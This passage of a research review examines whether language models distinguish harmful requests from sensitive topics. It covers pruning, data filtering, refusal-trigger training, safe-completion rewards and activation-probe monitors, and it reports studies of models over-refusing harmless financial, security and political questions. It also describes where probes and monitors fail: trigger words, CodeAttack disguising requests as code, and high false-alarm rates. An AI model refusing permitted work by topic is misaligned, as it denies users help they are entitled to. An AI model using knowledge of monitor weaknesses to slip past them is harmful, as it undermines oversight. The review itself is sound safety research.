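The transfer between harm types mentioned earlier has better evidence. Orgad and colleagues chose weights to prune using one category, such as malware, and tested the pruned model on another, such as hate speech, excluding prompts that belonged to both. Harmful output still fell substantially in almost every combination. The weights for different harm categories also overlapped consistently, but they shared almost nothing with the weights for trivia. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct,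 Unified Mechanism*. The later title describes the mechanism as shared across harm types rather than unified, which is a safer description of overlapping sets of weights.

These categories could be linked because they are all harmful, or because safety training taught the models to refuse them all. Results from OLMo-3, an open 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released copies from each stage of training, point towards the second explanation. The table gives the largest reduction in harmful output that pruning achieved while lowering trivia accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. Both columns are for models under attack, and in the second Orgad and colleagues had also disabled refusal.

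| Training stage | Reduction in harmful output | Reduction with refusal disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training on text | 47% | not tested |
| Further training on selected text | 55% | not tested |
| Training on long texts | 78% | not tested |
| Fine-tuning on example replies | 82% | 39% |
| Preference optimisation | 98% | 94% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99% | 96% |

Fine-tuning on example replies seems to have made the model easier to push into refusing, because most of the reduction in harmful output disappeared when the model could not refuse. After preference optimisation, which trains the model to favour better replies over worse ones, pruning damaged the model's ability to produce harmful content. Orgad and colleagues caution that each stage also adds more training in general, so a controlled experiment would have to establish whether preference optimisation caused the change.

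This differs from the pattern for harm signals in activations, which are already strong in base models. A base model can apparently represent the difference between harmful and harmless prompts without having separable weights for producing harmful text. Separability also increased with model size in the Qwen2.5 family, where harmful production was inseparable from general ability at 1.5 billion parameters, separable with considerable loss of that ability at 7 billion, and most separable at 14 and 32 billion. Nobody knows whether the trend continues in frontier models, which are far larger.

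### Refusing harmless financial advice

If the pruned weights dealt only with harm, removing them shouldn't affect answers to harmless financial questions. Orgad and colleagues chose financial advice as a test because models learn to refuse some requests for it, such as those about insider trading, but should answer most.

| Model | Refusals before | After | Answers with an apology before | After |
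|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.3% | 70.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0% | 1.4% | 0% | 73.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0% | 0.5% | 0% | 45.9% |

Llama went from answering nearly all of these harmless questions to refusing most of them. The Qwen models usually apologised but then answered. Orgad and colleagues conclude that the mechanism remains closely tied to the topics the models have learned to refuse, so disturbing it also changes how they respond to harmless requests close to those topics.

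This result is their most direct evidence on whether topic and harm are separate. The pruning procedure protected weights that mattered for harmless Alpaca instructions, but few of those instructions would have come close to a forbidden subject. It could therefore separate harmful replies from everyday ones without separating them from harmless replies on a sensitive topic. The same problem affected harm directions fitted to AdvBench and Alpaca. Adding harmless financial, medical and security questions to the protected set would show whether pruning can separate harm from topic more cleanly. Some of the increase may also reflect general caution, because pruned models refused harmless requests more widely.

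### Recognised as harmful, answered anyway

A model's behaviour can also fail to match its harm recognition when nobody has deliberately damaged the model. Li and Harris (2026), in *SafeDepth*, studied versions of Llama-3-8B that save computation by skipping some layers for some tokens. For 62 of 200 harmful prompts, a linear probe at layer 20 classified the prompt as dangerous, but the model still gave a harmful answer. In a few other cases, skipping or restoring a single later layer changed a refusal into a harmful answer or the reverse. The probe may have been detecting topic rather than harm, so the 62 cases show only that an internal warning signal does not always lead to refusal.

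One of Li and Harris's examples does hold the topic fixed. They took a request for a tutorial on finding and repairing flaws in login systems, and replaced its final activation at layer 16 with the one from a request for a tutorial on exploiting such flaws. The model then began by saying it couldn't provide tutorials, but went on to outline how developers could repair the flaws. It had become more reluctant, but it still addressed the harmless task. Inserting a random activation of the same size didn't produce the reluctant opening. This is nearly the swap between the password request and the firewall question that the first section proposed, but it is a single example, and it shows a change only in the tone of refusal. Li and Harris did not ask the model whether it now considered the request harmful.

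Together, these studies separate recognising harm from producing it and, less cleanly, from refusing. No published study appears to have tested for a double dissociation, in which topic recognition and harm recognition can each be impaired without impairing the other. The pruning method could be adapted to test this by removing two sets of weights separately. The first set would be the weights used to judge matched pairs for harm, excluding those needed to answer specialist exam questions. The second would be the weights used to identify a prompt's subject, excluding those needed for the harm judgements.

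### Models that never learned the subject

The TriviaQA experiment shows that it is hard to remove knowledge from a finished model. Developers can instead keep a subject out of the training data, which allows the converse test of whether a model that knows little about a dangerous subject still treats requests about it as harmful.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered to remove material related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of documents. The filtered models did little better than chance on the harder of two tests of knowledge about these threats, and showed no loss in unrelated subjects. They could still use a passage containing the answer when the prompt included one, so they could follow a text about the subject without having memorised the facts.

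These models can't be used as they stand to answer the question about harm. They have had no chat training, so they haven't learned to refuse, and the main experiments test their knowledge rather than whether they distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones. Nobody appears to have tested for this distinction in later filtered models either.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, come closest to answering this question, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and hid medical words and phrases from them during training. The largest models scored around chance on medical exams, but linear probes on their activations could still distinguish medical text from other text almost as well as probes on an unfiltered model. Recognising a topic, at least at this coarse level,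 evidently requires very little knowledge of it.

Rathi and Radford then trained the models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary instructions. The model that had seen the least medical text refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more of the ordinary instructions. They suggest this model had learned to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. In support of this, probes on the filtered models did poorly at telling neurology from infectious disease, two fields that would be equally unfamiliar.

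The experiment concerns only topic recognition, because the health questions were harmless and the models learned to refuse them all. It also suggests that when a filtered model is tested on dangerous biology and refuses a request about a pathogen, it may have recognised only that the words are unfamiliar.

Filtering out examples of harmful language, by contrast, can make a model worse at recognising it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of OLMo-1B on a fixed amount of clean web text, plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an internet forum known for abusive posts. The more 4chan text a model had seen, the better it detected toxic statements, whereas its general knowledge improved only with moderate amounts. Li and colleagues also trained probes on the model's attention heads, the units that carry information between tokens. When 4chan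 text made up a quarter of the training data, the probes' average accuracy was about one percentage point higher than with none, and more heads were especially good at detecting toxicity.

Models can recognise a subject whose facts they never learned, and they are somewhat worse at recognising toxicity when their training data contains few examples of it. Both results would be expected if topic knowledge and harm recognition came from partly different training data. But the results come from different models, and toxicity means abusive language, which has little to do with whether a calmly worded request would help somebody spread a disease.

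O'Brien and colleagues have released their filtered and unfiltered models, which share an architecture, so other researchers could run the missing test. They could fit a harm direction to matched pairs on other subjects and apply it to pairs about biology in both models. If harm recognition doesn't depend on knowing the subject, the filtered model should do as well as the unfiltered one when a request states its purpose, such as making a flatmate ill. It should do worse when the danger lies in a fact it never learned, as with a request to combine two innocent-sounding materials. The test would also need harmless questions about the missing parts of biology, to make sure the direction wasn't responding to unfamiliar words.

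## What the evidence means for safety training

Safety training can teach a model to tell harm from topic only if the training examples themselves separate the two. In a common form of safety training, developers fine-tune a model on harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with helpful answers. They minimise

L = α × (loss on the refusals) + (1 − α) × (loss on the helpful answers)

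where α sets the balance between them. No term in this formula stands for harm. The loss falls whenever the model refuses prompts from one pile and answers prompts from the other, whatever feature it uses to tell the piles apart.

### How a model learns to refuse by topic

Suppose the harmful pile in the first section's toy model contains a hacking request at (4, 1) and the harmless pile contains a cooking request at (0, 0). A rule that refuses by harm and a rule that refuses by topic both fit these examples perfectly. They have the same loss and would earn the same reward under reinforcement learning, so training on these examples does not favour the harm rule. The refusal rule with the widest margin between the two points uses the direction (4, 1), as the unmatched detector did, and makes the same two errors.

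Adding one harmless hacking question, at (4, 0), changes the rule. Both harmless examples now lie on the topic axis, and the widest-margin rule uses only the harm coordinate, with a threshold of 0.5. A model following this rule also refuses the poisoning request, although the training data contains no harmful cooking. Real models have far more than two coordinates, but the example shows why a few well-chosen harmless prompts could change the learned rule more than thousands of unrelated ones.

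If the training data contains no harmless examples, a model can minimise the loss by refusing everything. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Safety for Whom?* when they trained Qwen3-8B solely to refuse requests for political manipulation and propaganda. Its refusal rate on new requests of this kind rose from 9.5% to 84.8%. Its average rate of unsafe responses on three general benchmarks, which cover many other kinds of harm, fell from 26.3% to 0.1%.

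Those figures probably mean that training on politics taught the model to refuse almost anything sensitive, because it also went from refusing 2% of XSTest's safe questions to refusing 74%. Without the XSTest result, the figures would suggest that the model had learned a general concept of harm. A model that refuses by topic should also miss harm on unfamiliar topics, but this experiment gives no sign of that, perhaps because the refusals spread so widely.

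### Refusal triggers

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied which parts of a harmful training prompt a model learns to refuse. They define a refusal trigger as what remains of the prompt after removing the cues that directly signal harmful intent. To extract triggers, they had GPT-4o rewrite each harmful prompt, keeping its harmless events and wording. For instance, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became a question about opening the cabinet and retrieving the documents legally. They kept a trigger only if GPT-4o was willing to answer it.

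They then trained an "uncensored" version of Llama-3 8B, which rarely refused anything, on the original harmful prompts. Before training, it refused 3.6% of the triggers. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them. When harmless examples carried 80% of the weight in the loss, it still refused 71%. That model refused 45% of looser rewrites, which dropped details such as the filing cabinet. The model had therefore attached refusal partly to the harmless content of its training prompts. That content includes topic and phrasing, such as "Can you help me", so the experiment doesn't isolate topic.

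Xue and colleagues also looked for the effect in the model's activations. They compared the last-token activations of harmless user queries from the Koala collection with those of the triggers, averaging the cosine similarity over layer 15 and later layers. The queries that a trained Llama 2 model refused were closer to their nearest triggers than the queries it answered.

The similarity in activations is weaker evidence than the rewriting experiment. The trained model refused nearly all the triggers, and activations late in the prompt partly reflect an upcoming refusal. Two prompts could therefore have similar activations just because the model was about to refuse both. Measuring the similarity in the model before safety training would avoid this problem.

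The proposed remedy is to add the triggers to the training data as harmless examples with helpful answers. Xue and colleagues compared 248 of these with about 22,000 Alpaca examples. Their most useful test is JailbreakBench, which has 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones written to mirror them. A model that refused based only on topic would refuse both sets about equally, so the difference in refusal rates roughly measures how much refusal depends on harm.

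| Training of the Llama-3 model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless counterparts refused | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 10% | 10 |
| Fine-tuning, with Alpaca | 100% | 96% | 4 |
| Fine-tuning, with triggers | 97% | 56% | 41 |
| Reinforcement learning, with Alpaca | 100% | 67% | 33 |
| Reinforcement learning, with triggers | 95% | 18% | 77 |

After fine-tuning with Alpaca, the model refused every harmful prompt but was slightly worse at separating harmful prompts from their harmless counterparts than before any safety training. The triggers helped a great deal, but the fine-tuned model still refused more than half of the harmless counterparts, and the equivalent Qwen2.5 model refused 75%. The triggers also reduced safety. On SorryBench, another set of harmful requests, the fine-tuned Llama model answered 1.4% with Alpaca and 8.0% with triggers. Under reinforcement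 learning, the share rose from 8.2% to 25.3%.

The Alpaca baseline looks suspiciously bad. The fine-tuned model refused 96% of primary-school maths problems, which have little in common with the harmful prompts, and 22,000 everyday examples should have been enough to prevent that. A different comparison supports close matching without relying on Alpaca. When Xue and colleagues replaced the triggers with their own looser rewrites, refusals of harmless Koala queries rose from 21% to 55%, and to 60% when the rewrites were even further from the originals.

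### Pairs with the same subject

López-Ávila and colleagues paired each harmless prompt with a harmful one about the same event or institution, so that only the requested act differs. In one pair, the harmless prompt asks what role the Australian Border Force played in the country's 2020 refugee policy, and the harmful prompt asks for a text that condemns the force's work as malicious. The researchers wanted to teach a boundary that a particular organisation might choose, such as a public body whose assistant has to stay out of political campaigning, even though many people wouldn't call the second request harmful.

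Adding about 5,000 harmless prompts of this kind reduced the refusal rate for harmless prompts in new pairs from 32.9% to 4.2%. The refusal rate for harmful prompts fell from 91.9% to 87.7%. The difference between the two rates grew from 59 to 84 percentage points because the model refused far fewer harmless prompts.

In a second comparison, where the training data already included general harmless examples, the paired prompts cut refusals on the harmless side from 53.0% to 4.6% in Qwen3-8B and from 82.0% to 28.7% in a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The improvement did not extend to XSTest's safe questions, where refusals stayed at 13.2% in Qwen and rose slightly in the DeepSeek model, from 18.0% to 19.2%.

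In the toy model, a matched example on one topic corrects the refusal rule for every topic only if all topics share a single harm axis. If hacking and weapons have separate harm axes, a harmless hacking question corrects the rule for hacking, but a harmless question about weapons is still refused. One possible explanation for an improvement confined to politics is that the model had learned a separate distinction between harmful and harmless requests for that subject.

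Less interesting explanations are also possible. In the published examples, the harmless prompt is a question and the harmful one is a command, so the model could have learned to answer political questions and refuse political commands, just as probes can learn phrasing instead of harm. What makes a political text one-sided may also have little to do with what makes a request about killing dangerous, in which case learning to recognise the first would not help the model recognise the second.

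Topic can't fully explain over-refusal either. For a set of general harmless prompts, López-Ávila and colleagues replaced answers from an outside source with answers that Qwen3-8B had written itself and a classifier had checked. The prompts, and therefore their topics, were almost identical, but refusals of XSTest's safe questions fell from 15.2% to 5.2%.

### Tying refusal to the harm signal

If a model already has a harm signal but sometimes ignores it, another option is to strengthen the link between that signal and refusal. This is the purpose of HARC, the training method that Chua and colleagues developed after finding that jailbreaks can suppress either signal. Let p_harm be the cosine between the activation at the end of the instruction and the harm direction, and p_ref the cosine between the activation at the end of the prompt and the refusal direction. The training minimises

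harmful prompt: max(0, 0.5 − p_harm) + max(0, 0.5 − p_ref)

harmless prompt: max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref)

Both cosines must therefore reach 0.5 on harmful prompts and drop to zero or below on harmless ones. Chua and colleagues apply the same losses to the first 32 tokens of the response, in case the model recognises the harm only after it starts writing. Two further loss terms train the model to refuse explicitly and keep its answers to harmless prompts close to those of the original model.

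The table shows results before and after training. The harmfulness scores, which run from 0 to 1, come from an automated judge. The first score is an average over four attacks, and the second is for only CodeAttack, which disguises a request as a programming task. CoCoNot is a second test of over-refusal.

| Model | Harmfulness, four attacks | Harmfulness, CodeAttack | XSTest safe questions refused | CoCoNot prompts refused |
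|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.43 → 0.09 | 0.35 → 0.29 | 10.9% → 3.5% | 7.4% → 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 → 0.13 | 0.42 → 0.34 | 9.1% → 2.6% | 9.4% → 4.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.62 → 0.06 | 0.69 → 0.24 | 4.8% → 6.5% | 2.0% → 7.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.52 → 0.15 | 0.63 → 0.44 | 0.4% → 3.5% | 2.7% → 14.8% |

These are good results for the smaller models. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data made Llama-3.1-8B refuse 23.9% of XSTest's safe questions. Adding the term that keeps harmless answers close to the original cut that figure to 6.5% without any coupling, so much of the improvement came from that term. Coupling the two directions cut it further, to 3.5%, and roughly halved the harmfulness score on the three attacks in that comparison. The larger models became safer but also over-refused more on both tests.

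HARC can only strengthen a harm signal that already exists, as Chua and colleagues acknowledge. CodeAttack prompts produce almost no such signal, which the researchers think is why CodeAttack remains the hardest attack to stop.

The opposite problem arises if the signal is present but tracks topic, because strengthening its link to refusal would then teach the model to refuse by topic more reliably. The prompts used to find the harm direction differ in topic as well as harm, and the training prompts, from another harmful collection and UltraChat, probably do too. Each loss pushes both cosines up or down according to the prompt's label, so any topic difference between the two sets of prompts can affect both cosines. Neither loss makes refusal depend on the harm signal, so the name "coupling" is also slightly misleading.

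The lower refusal rates on XSTest are somewhat reassuring, but XSTest is the wrong test for this problem. Schwarz's probes passed nearly all of XSTest's safe questions but failed on matched pairs, and a model trained with HARC could do the same. Chua and colleagues could check this by testing their models on Schwarz's pairs, and by refitting the harm direction to matched pairs before training.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

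All of these methods teach a model which requests to refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes an alternative that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, which trains a model mainly by judging its responses. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research with the same emphasis.

Yuan and colleagues illustrate the problem with two prompts asking how to ignite a pyrogen, a material common in fireworks, from a distance. Both ask for the same currents, battery type and wire length. OpenAI's o3, which had learned to refuse by judging the request, answered the prompt phrased as a technical calculation but refused the one that began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance". The topic and the information requested were the same, so o3 must have been responding to the phrasing or to the intent it suggested.

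In safe-completion training, one reward model scores the safety s of an answer from 0 to 1, and another scores its helpfulness h on the same scale. The reward is their product:

r = h × s

Suppose that full instructions for a dangerous device score h = 1 and s = 0, a bare refusal scores h = 0.1 and s = 1, and a general explanation with safety advice scores h = 0.6 and s = 1. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to give the explanation. Under the same formula, refusing a harmless question about a sensitive subject gets a reward of 0.1, while a full answer would get 1. Refusing by topic therefore lowers the model's reward, provided that the training prompts include such questions.

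Yuan and colleagues compared safe-completion training with refusal training in otherwise identical models, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. Safe-completion training made answers safer when the user's intent was unclear and left safety about the same when the intent was plainly benign or malicious. In a separate comparison on requests related to illegal activity, human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's more helpful in 30%.

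The method complicates questions about whether models recognise harm, partly because the reward model now has to tell harm from topic and can make the same mistakes. When OpenAI investigated one of GPT-5.5's safety scores, it traced the score to requests to translate text with disallowed content. Translating such text doesn't break OpenAI's rules, so the grader apparently reacted to the content of the text rather than what the model did with it.

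An answer can be equally dangerous whoever asks for it. A program that copies saved passwords works as well on a colleague's laptop as on the user's own, so a judge that saw only the program couldn't distinguish a request to steal a colleague's passwords from a request to copy one's own. OpenAI's policy therefore still requires the model to refuse when a user states a clear intention to do harm, even if the information itself would be allowed. A model trained on answers still needs to recognise harmful requests, though it doesn't need to be sure about as many of them.

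OpenAI has kept this approach. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, uses the rate of safe completions as its main measure on difficult prompts from real users. GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and was also more helpful with legitimate ones, including those on sensitive topics. But OpenAI also trained the model to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk, so the same request can get a different response depending on who sends it.

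Outside testing of a later model shows how much such behaviour can vary between versions. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant that rarely refused requests in a benchmark about evading screening. This variant was tested without the separate classifiers that normally screen biology conversations. After SecureBio reported the result, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. Versions with all the usual safeguards had refused throughout. Developers want the model to refuse every harmful request here, but a model that had only learned to refuse the whole subject would do so too.

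### What would show that a model had learned harm

The difference between refusal rates on matched harmful and harmless prompts is a better measure than either rate alone. As with harm probes, the test has to use topics that the training left out. Suppose a developer trains a model on matched pairs about computing, medicine and politics, with questions and commands among both the harmful and the harmless prompts, and then tests it on cooking. If the model refuses to help poison a flatmate but readily suggests how to get more iron into her soup, neither topic nor sentence form can explain the result. The best test topics would be absent from the safety training but familiar from the model's earlier training, since unfamiliar words may themselves prompt a refusal.

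HARC needs its own control. Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same prompts, one using a harm direction fitted to matched pairs and the other using a topic direction fitted only to harmless prompts. If the second copy resisted attacks just as well, the benefit wouldn't depend on harm recognition.

Behaviour on new topics could still come from a large collection of narrow rules that happens to cover them. To test for that, researchers could take a harm direction fitted to other topics and delete it from the trained model. If the model uses a general harm signal, it should then start helping with the poisoning while still giving correct cooking times. Deleting the direction for cooking should make its recipes worse without making it more likely to help with the poisoning.

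## What the evidence means for monitoring

Safety training doesn't make a model refuse every harmful request, so developers also run monitors, which check conversations and block or escalate the suspicious ones. A monitor can be a second language model that reads the text, or a probe that reads the activations of the model holding the conversation.

Probes are attractive mainly because they require little extra computation, since they use activations the monitored model already computes to reply. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, estimate that a probe on Llama-3.3-70B needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate monitor with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion. This makes it practical for a developer to run a probe on every conversation.

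A probe that reads the harm signal might also catch harmful requests that the model fails to refuse, because the signal stays strong under some jailbreaks and remains after researchers remove the refusal direction.

All of this depends on the probe detecting harm rather than topic. A probe that detected topic would flag doctors who ask about overdoses, security staff who examine malware and biologists who work with pathogens. It would also miss harm on topics absent from its training data, such as the poisoned soup. Wang and colleagues' probes missed most harmful prompts from unfamiliar datasets. A probe for harmful text may also fail to detect an AI agent misusing a tool, since the two kinds of danger appear to lie along different directions.

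### Latent Guard

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* introduces Latent Guard, a detector built to use the harm signal. Zhao and colleagues report that it matched or outperformed Llama Guard 3 across several jailbreak methods. On one class of prompts, with Qwen2 as the monitored model, Latent Guard scored 75% and Llama Guard 3 scored 17.8%.

That is a remarkable lead for a detector that only compares each activation with the averages for harmful and harmless instructions. But a detector can score well on harmful prompts by flagging too much, or on harmless ones by flagging too little, so judging it requires scores on similar prompts of both kinds. Mishra and colleagues tested harmful and harmless requests in the same jailbreak wrapping, and Llama Guard 3 did much better than Latent Guard.

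Zhao and colleagues also found that Latent Guard withstands fine-tuning designed to make a model accept harmful instructions. This would help a company that lets customers fine-tune its models. More extensive training can still make a probe fail. When Llorente-Saguer applied the harm direction from the base version of Gemma-3 to the chat version, the AUROC fell only from 0.979 to 0.922. But with the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 75% to 18%.

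### What a 1% false-alarm rate means

The second measure, TPR at 1% FPR, is closer to what a developer needs to know. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that would flag a large part of ordinary traffic. A monitor has to work at a threshold where false alarms are rare, and detectors with similar AUROCs can differ greatly there.

Suppose a monitor checks a million prompts, of which 1,000 are harmful. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it wrongly flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless prompts. Across twelve small models, Llorente-Saguer's best directions had a mean AUROC of 0.982 and, at this false-alarm rate, a mean true-positive rate of 0.797. They would therefore catch 797 of the harmful prompts, and only about 7% of their 10,787 flags would be correct. The table repeats the calculation for other detectors in the same study.

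| Detector | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR | Harmful prompts caught, of 1,000 | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised direction, mean of 12 models | 0.982 | 0.797 | 797 | 7.4% |
| Difference in means, mean of 12 models | 0.975 | 0.706 | 706 | 6.6% |
| A deployed safety classifier with 9 billion parameters | 0.94 | 0.30 | 300 | 2.9% |
| Gemma-3 base direction on the chat model | 0.922 | 0.175 | 175 | 1.7% |

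In general, if a share π of prompts is harmful, T is the share of these that the monitor catches and F is its false-alarm rate, then

share of flags that are right = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

F would have to be about 0.08% for half the flags in this example to be right, with T still at 0.797. The problem is worse for rarer harms: if only ten prompts in the million were harmful, the monitor would catch eight and still raise about 10,000 false alarms.

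The false-alarm rate can also be higher than planned. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) compared four probes with two text monitors on responses written by Qwen2.5-32B. Each threshold was set to give 1% false alarms on one dataset, and the rate was measured on another. The probes' rates were 2.5% to 6.8%, and the text monitors' were 0.2% and 2.1%. At 6.8%, a monitor would raise nearly 68,000 false alarms in a million prompts.

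An average false-alarm rate also doesn't show whose prompts get flagged. Llorente-Saguer's harmless prompts were everyday Alpaca instructions and XSTest's safe questions, which include few requests like those a working biologist or security analyst would make. Suppose one harmless prompt in a hundred closely resembles a harmful one, and a monitor flags 69% of these, the lowest rate among Schwarz's probes, and 1% of other harmless prompts. The prompts that resemble harmful ones would account for about 41% of all false alarms.

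### Asking the model to classify the prompt

David and Fomin improved probes by adding a short instruction after the user's prompt, telling the model to begin its answer by classifying the input as malicious or benign. They read the activation at the end of this instruction, then discarded the instruction so that it didn't affect the model's reply to the user.

They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, holding out each of 13 datasets in turn. Nine of the datasets contained malicious prompts. The table shows the average change in AUROC on those nine, in points out of 100, compared with adding no instruction.

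| Text added after the prompt | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact | −0.14 | +0.07 | +1.29 |
| An instruction to read carefully | −0.44 | +0.76 | +0.61 |
| Classify as "A" or "B" | +3.61 | +1.18 | +2.71 |
| Classify as "malicious" or "benign" | +3.82 | +0.59 | +3.23 |

The largest gain was about 4 points. Surprisingly, the labels A and B did about as well as the real ones, although the model had no way to know what they stood for. In Llama and Gemma, the two versions were statistically equivalent. The real labels did increase the share of malicious prompts caught at a strict threshold, with false alarms at 1%.

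Instructing a model to classify its inputs seems to make differences between them easier for a probe to detect, whatever the classification is about. In Gemma, malicious prompts from different sources originally differed from benign ones in different ways. With the instruction added, those differences were more similar across sources, and the AUROC of probes applied to a new source rose from 0.74 to 0.93.

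David and Fomin explicitly make no claim that the instruction brings out the model's judgement of harm. They cite Wang and colleagues' finding that probes can rely on trigger words and on patterns of instruction. The A and B labels contain no attack vocabulary, so alarming words in the added text can't explain the gain. But the added text is itself a pattern of instruction, so they can't rule out that the probe relies on that pattern. Their scoring also compares the malicious prompts from every dataset with the same pool of benign ones, so anything that the malicious datasets share and the benign pool lacks could raise the AUROC, whether or not it is harm.

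### High stakes in every domain

McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to detect conversations that could have serious consequences, which is different from detecting harmful intent. For example, a patient's question about chest pain is high-stakes but legitimate. A flag from such a probe is therefore a reason to review the conversation more closely, but not to block it.

The researchers tried to stop the probe from learning topic. They had GPT-4o generate pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, with the same broad domain and the same kinds of people. In one pair about teachers, students and the environment, the high-stakes situation is a class discovering that a chemical plant is polluting the sea, and the low-stakes one is a class losing interest in its compost bin. GPT-4o then wrote prompts for the two situations that were as similar as possible. The pairs share a domain,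 but they are less closely matched in topic than Schwarz's pairs.

Vocabulary was harder to control. Particular words made the stakes of the first prompts too easy to predict, so the researchers removed the prompts with the most predictive words. A classifier that only counted words was right on 88.9% of the training data, using words such as "crisis" to predict high stakes and "whiskers" to predict low. On conversations from six outside datasets, word statistics did far worse than the probe, so the probe must have learned more than vocabulary. But single words could still change its output. It flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, and stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted "emergency".

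The best probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91 on the outside datasets. But at a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. Real traffic would probably be harder to classify, because the researchers had removed ambiguous cases from the test data.

The probes did particularly badly on posts about mental health, where nearly every other monitor did better. McKenzie and colleagues don't know why. The unfamiliar topic may be part of the reason, since the training data excluded psychological harm, but it also excluded conversations in which a model uses software tools, and there the probes roughly kept up with the other monitors. On the datasets where they could test it, adding as few as 32 examples from the new setting improved the probes, so a developer who notices such a gap may be able to fix it with little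 extra data.

One proposal is to use probes as a first filter that passes 20% to 40% of low-stakes conversations to a more capable monitor. In a million mostly low-stakes conversations, that monitor would have to check several hundred thousand.

### Harmless security questions at Google

Google has put activation probes into production. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe the research behind probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose this domain partly because harmful requests closely resemble legitimate security work.

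The researchers addressed the topic problem mainly by including harmless security questions in the training data. Experts collected requests to explain past breaches, review code for weaknesses and help with security courses. The researchers also generated long conversations about security that resemble a gradual attack but never become malicious. With these "hard negatives", the probe can't succeed just by recognising that a prompt is about security.

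They also changed how the probe combines scores across tokens. A probe that averages its score over every token can miss a harmful request buried in a long document. The probe they selected computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and then takes the highest of these averages, much like the windowed probe for biology and chemistry described earlier. The table compares the selected probe with two simpler probes and with two language models that Kramár and colleagues prompted to act as monitors.

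| Monitor | Gradual attacks caught | Similar harmless conversations flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Ordinary coding prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 37% | 8% | 11% | 1.1% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 95% | 75% | 17% | 1.0% |
| Selected probe | 74% | 11% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 20% | 14% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 13% | 7% | 0.2% |

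The second probe behaves almost like a topic detector. It catches nearly every gradual attack, but it also flags three quarters of the harmless conversations on the same subject. The selected probe separates attacks from harmless conversations much better, and on single security questions it raises half as many false alarms as Gemini 2.5 Flash. The percentages for harmless conversations are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests that the test had only 61 of them, so small differences between these percentages mean little.

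Even the selected probe flags harmless security questions almost ten times as often as ordinary coding prompts. If each harmless security question had an independent 6.7% chance of being flagged, someone who asked 20 in a day would have a 75% chance of at least one false alarm, compared with 13% for someone who sent 20 ordinary coding prompts. A real security worker might get fewer false alarms, because the test questions were chosen to resemble attacks.

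Kramár and colleagues chose this imbalance deliberately. Their overall measure of error gives false alarms on ordinary prompts a weight of 50, missed attacks a weight of 5, and false alarms on hard negatives a weight of only 2. They consider occasional false alarms on security questions acceptable. They also set the threshold for raising an alarm using only ordinary prompts and short attacks, so the hard negatives affected the probe's training but not its threshold.

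A monitor for one domain doesn't need a general harm signal. A security monitor, for example, only has to tell harmful security requests from legitimate ones, so missing harm in other domains, as in the poisoned soup example, doesn't count against it. The Gemini results are good evidence that hard negatives and a better probe design can improve that distinction within one topic, but they don't show that the same probe would recognise harm in another.

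### Learning from the harmless part of a conversation

Anthropic's monitors for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons deal with sensitive topics through their training data. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version, which used written rules defining harmful and permitted content. Anthropic generated training examples from these rules and added large amounts of harmless text to reduce false alarms.

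In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) added a probe that reads every layer of the monitored model. Each training conversation has one label, but the probe has to give a score at every token. This causes a problem when two conversations open with the same harmless chemistry question and only one later becomes harmful. A standard loss would push the score for the shared opening towards 50%, which would train the probe to score ordinary chemistry as suspicious.

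Their solution is to weight the loss at each token t by

w_t = exp(z_t/τ) / (sum of exp(z/τ) over all tokens)

where z_t is the probe's score, averaged over the last 16 tokens, and τ controls how uneven the weights are. With τ = 1, a token with a score of −3 gets about 1/400 of the weight of a token with a score of +3. The probe can therefore treat the opening as harmless at almost no cost. In a conversation that stays harmless, a confident alarm gets a heavy weight and therefore a large penalty.

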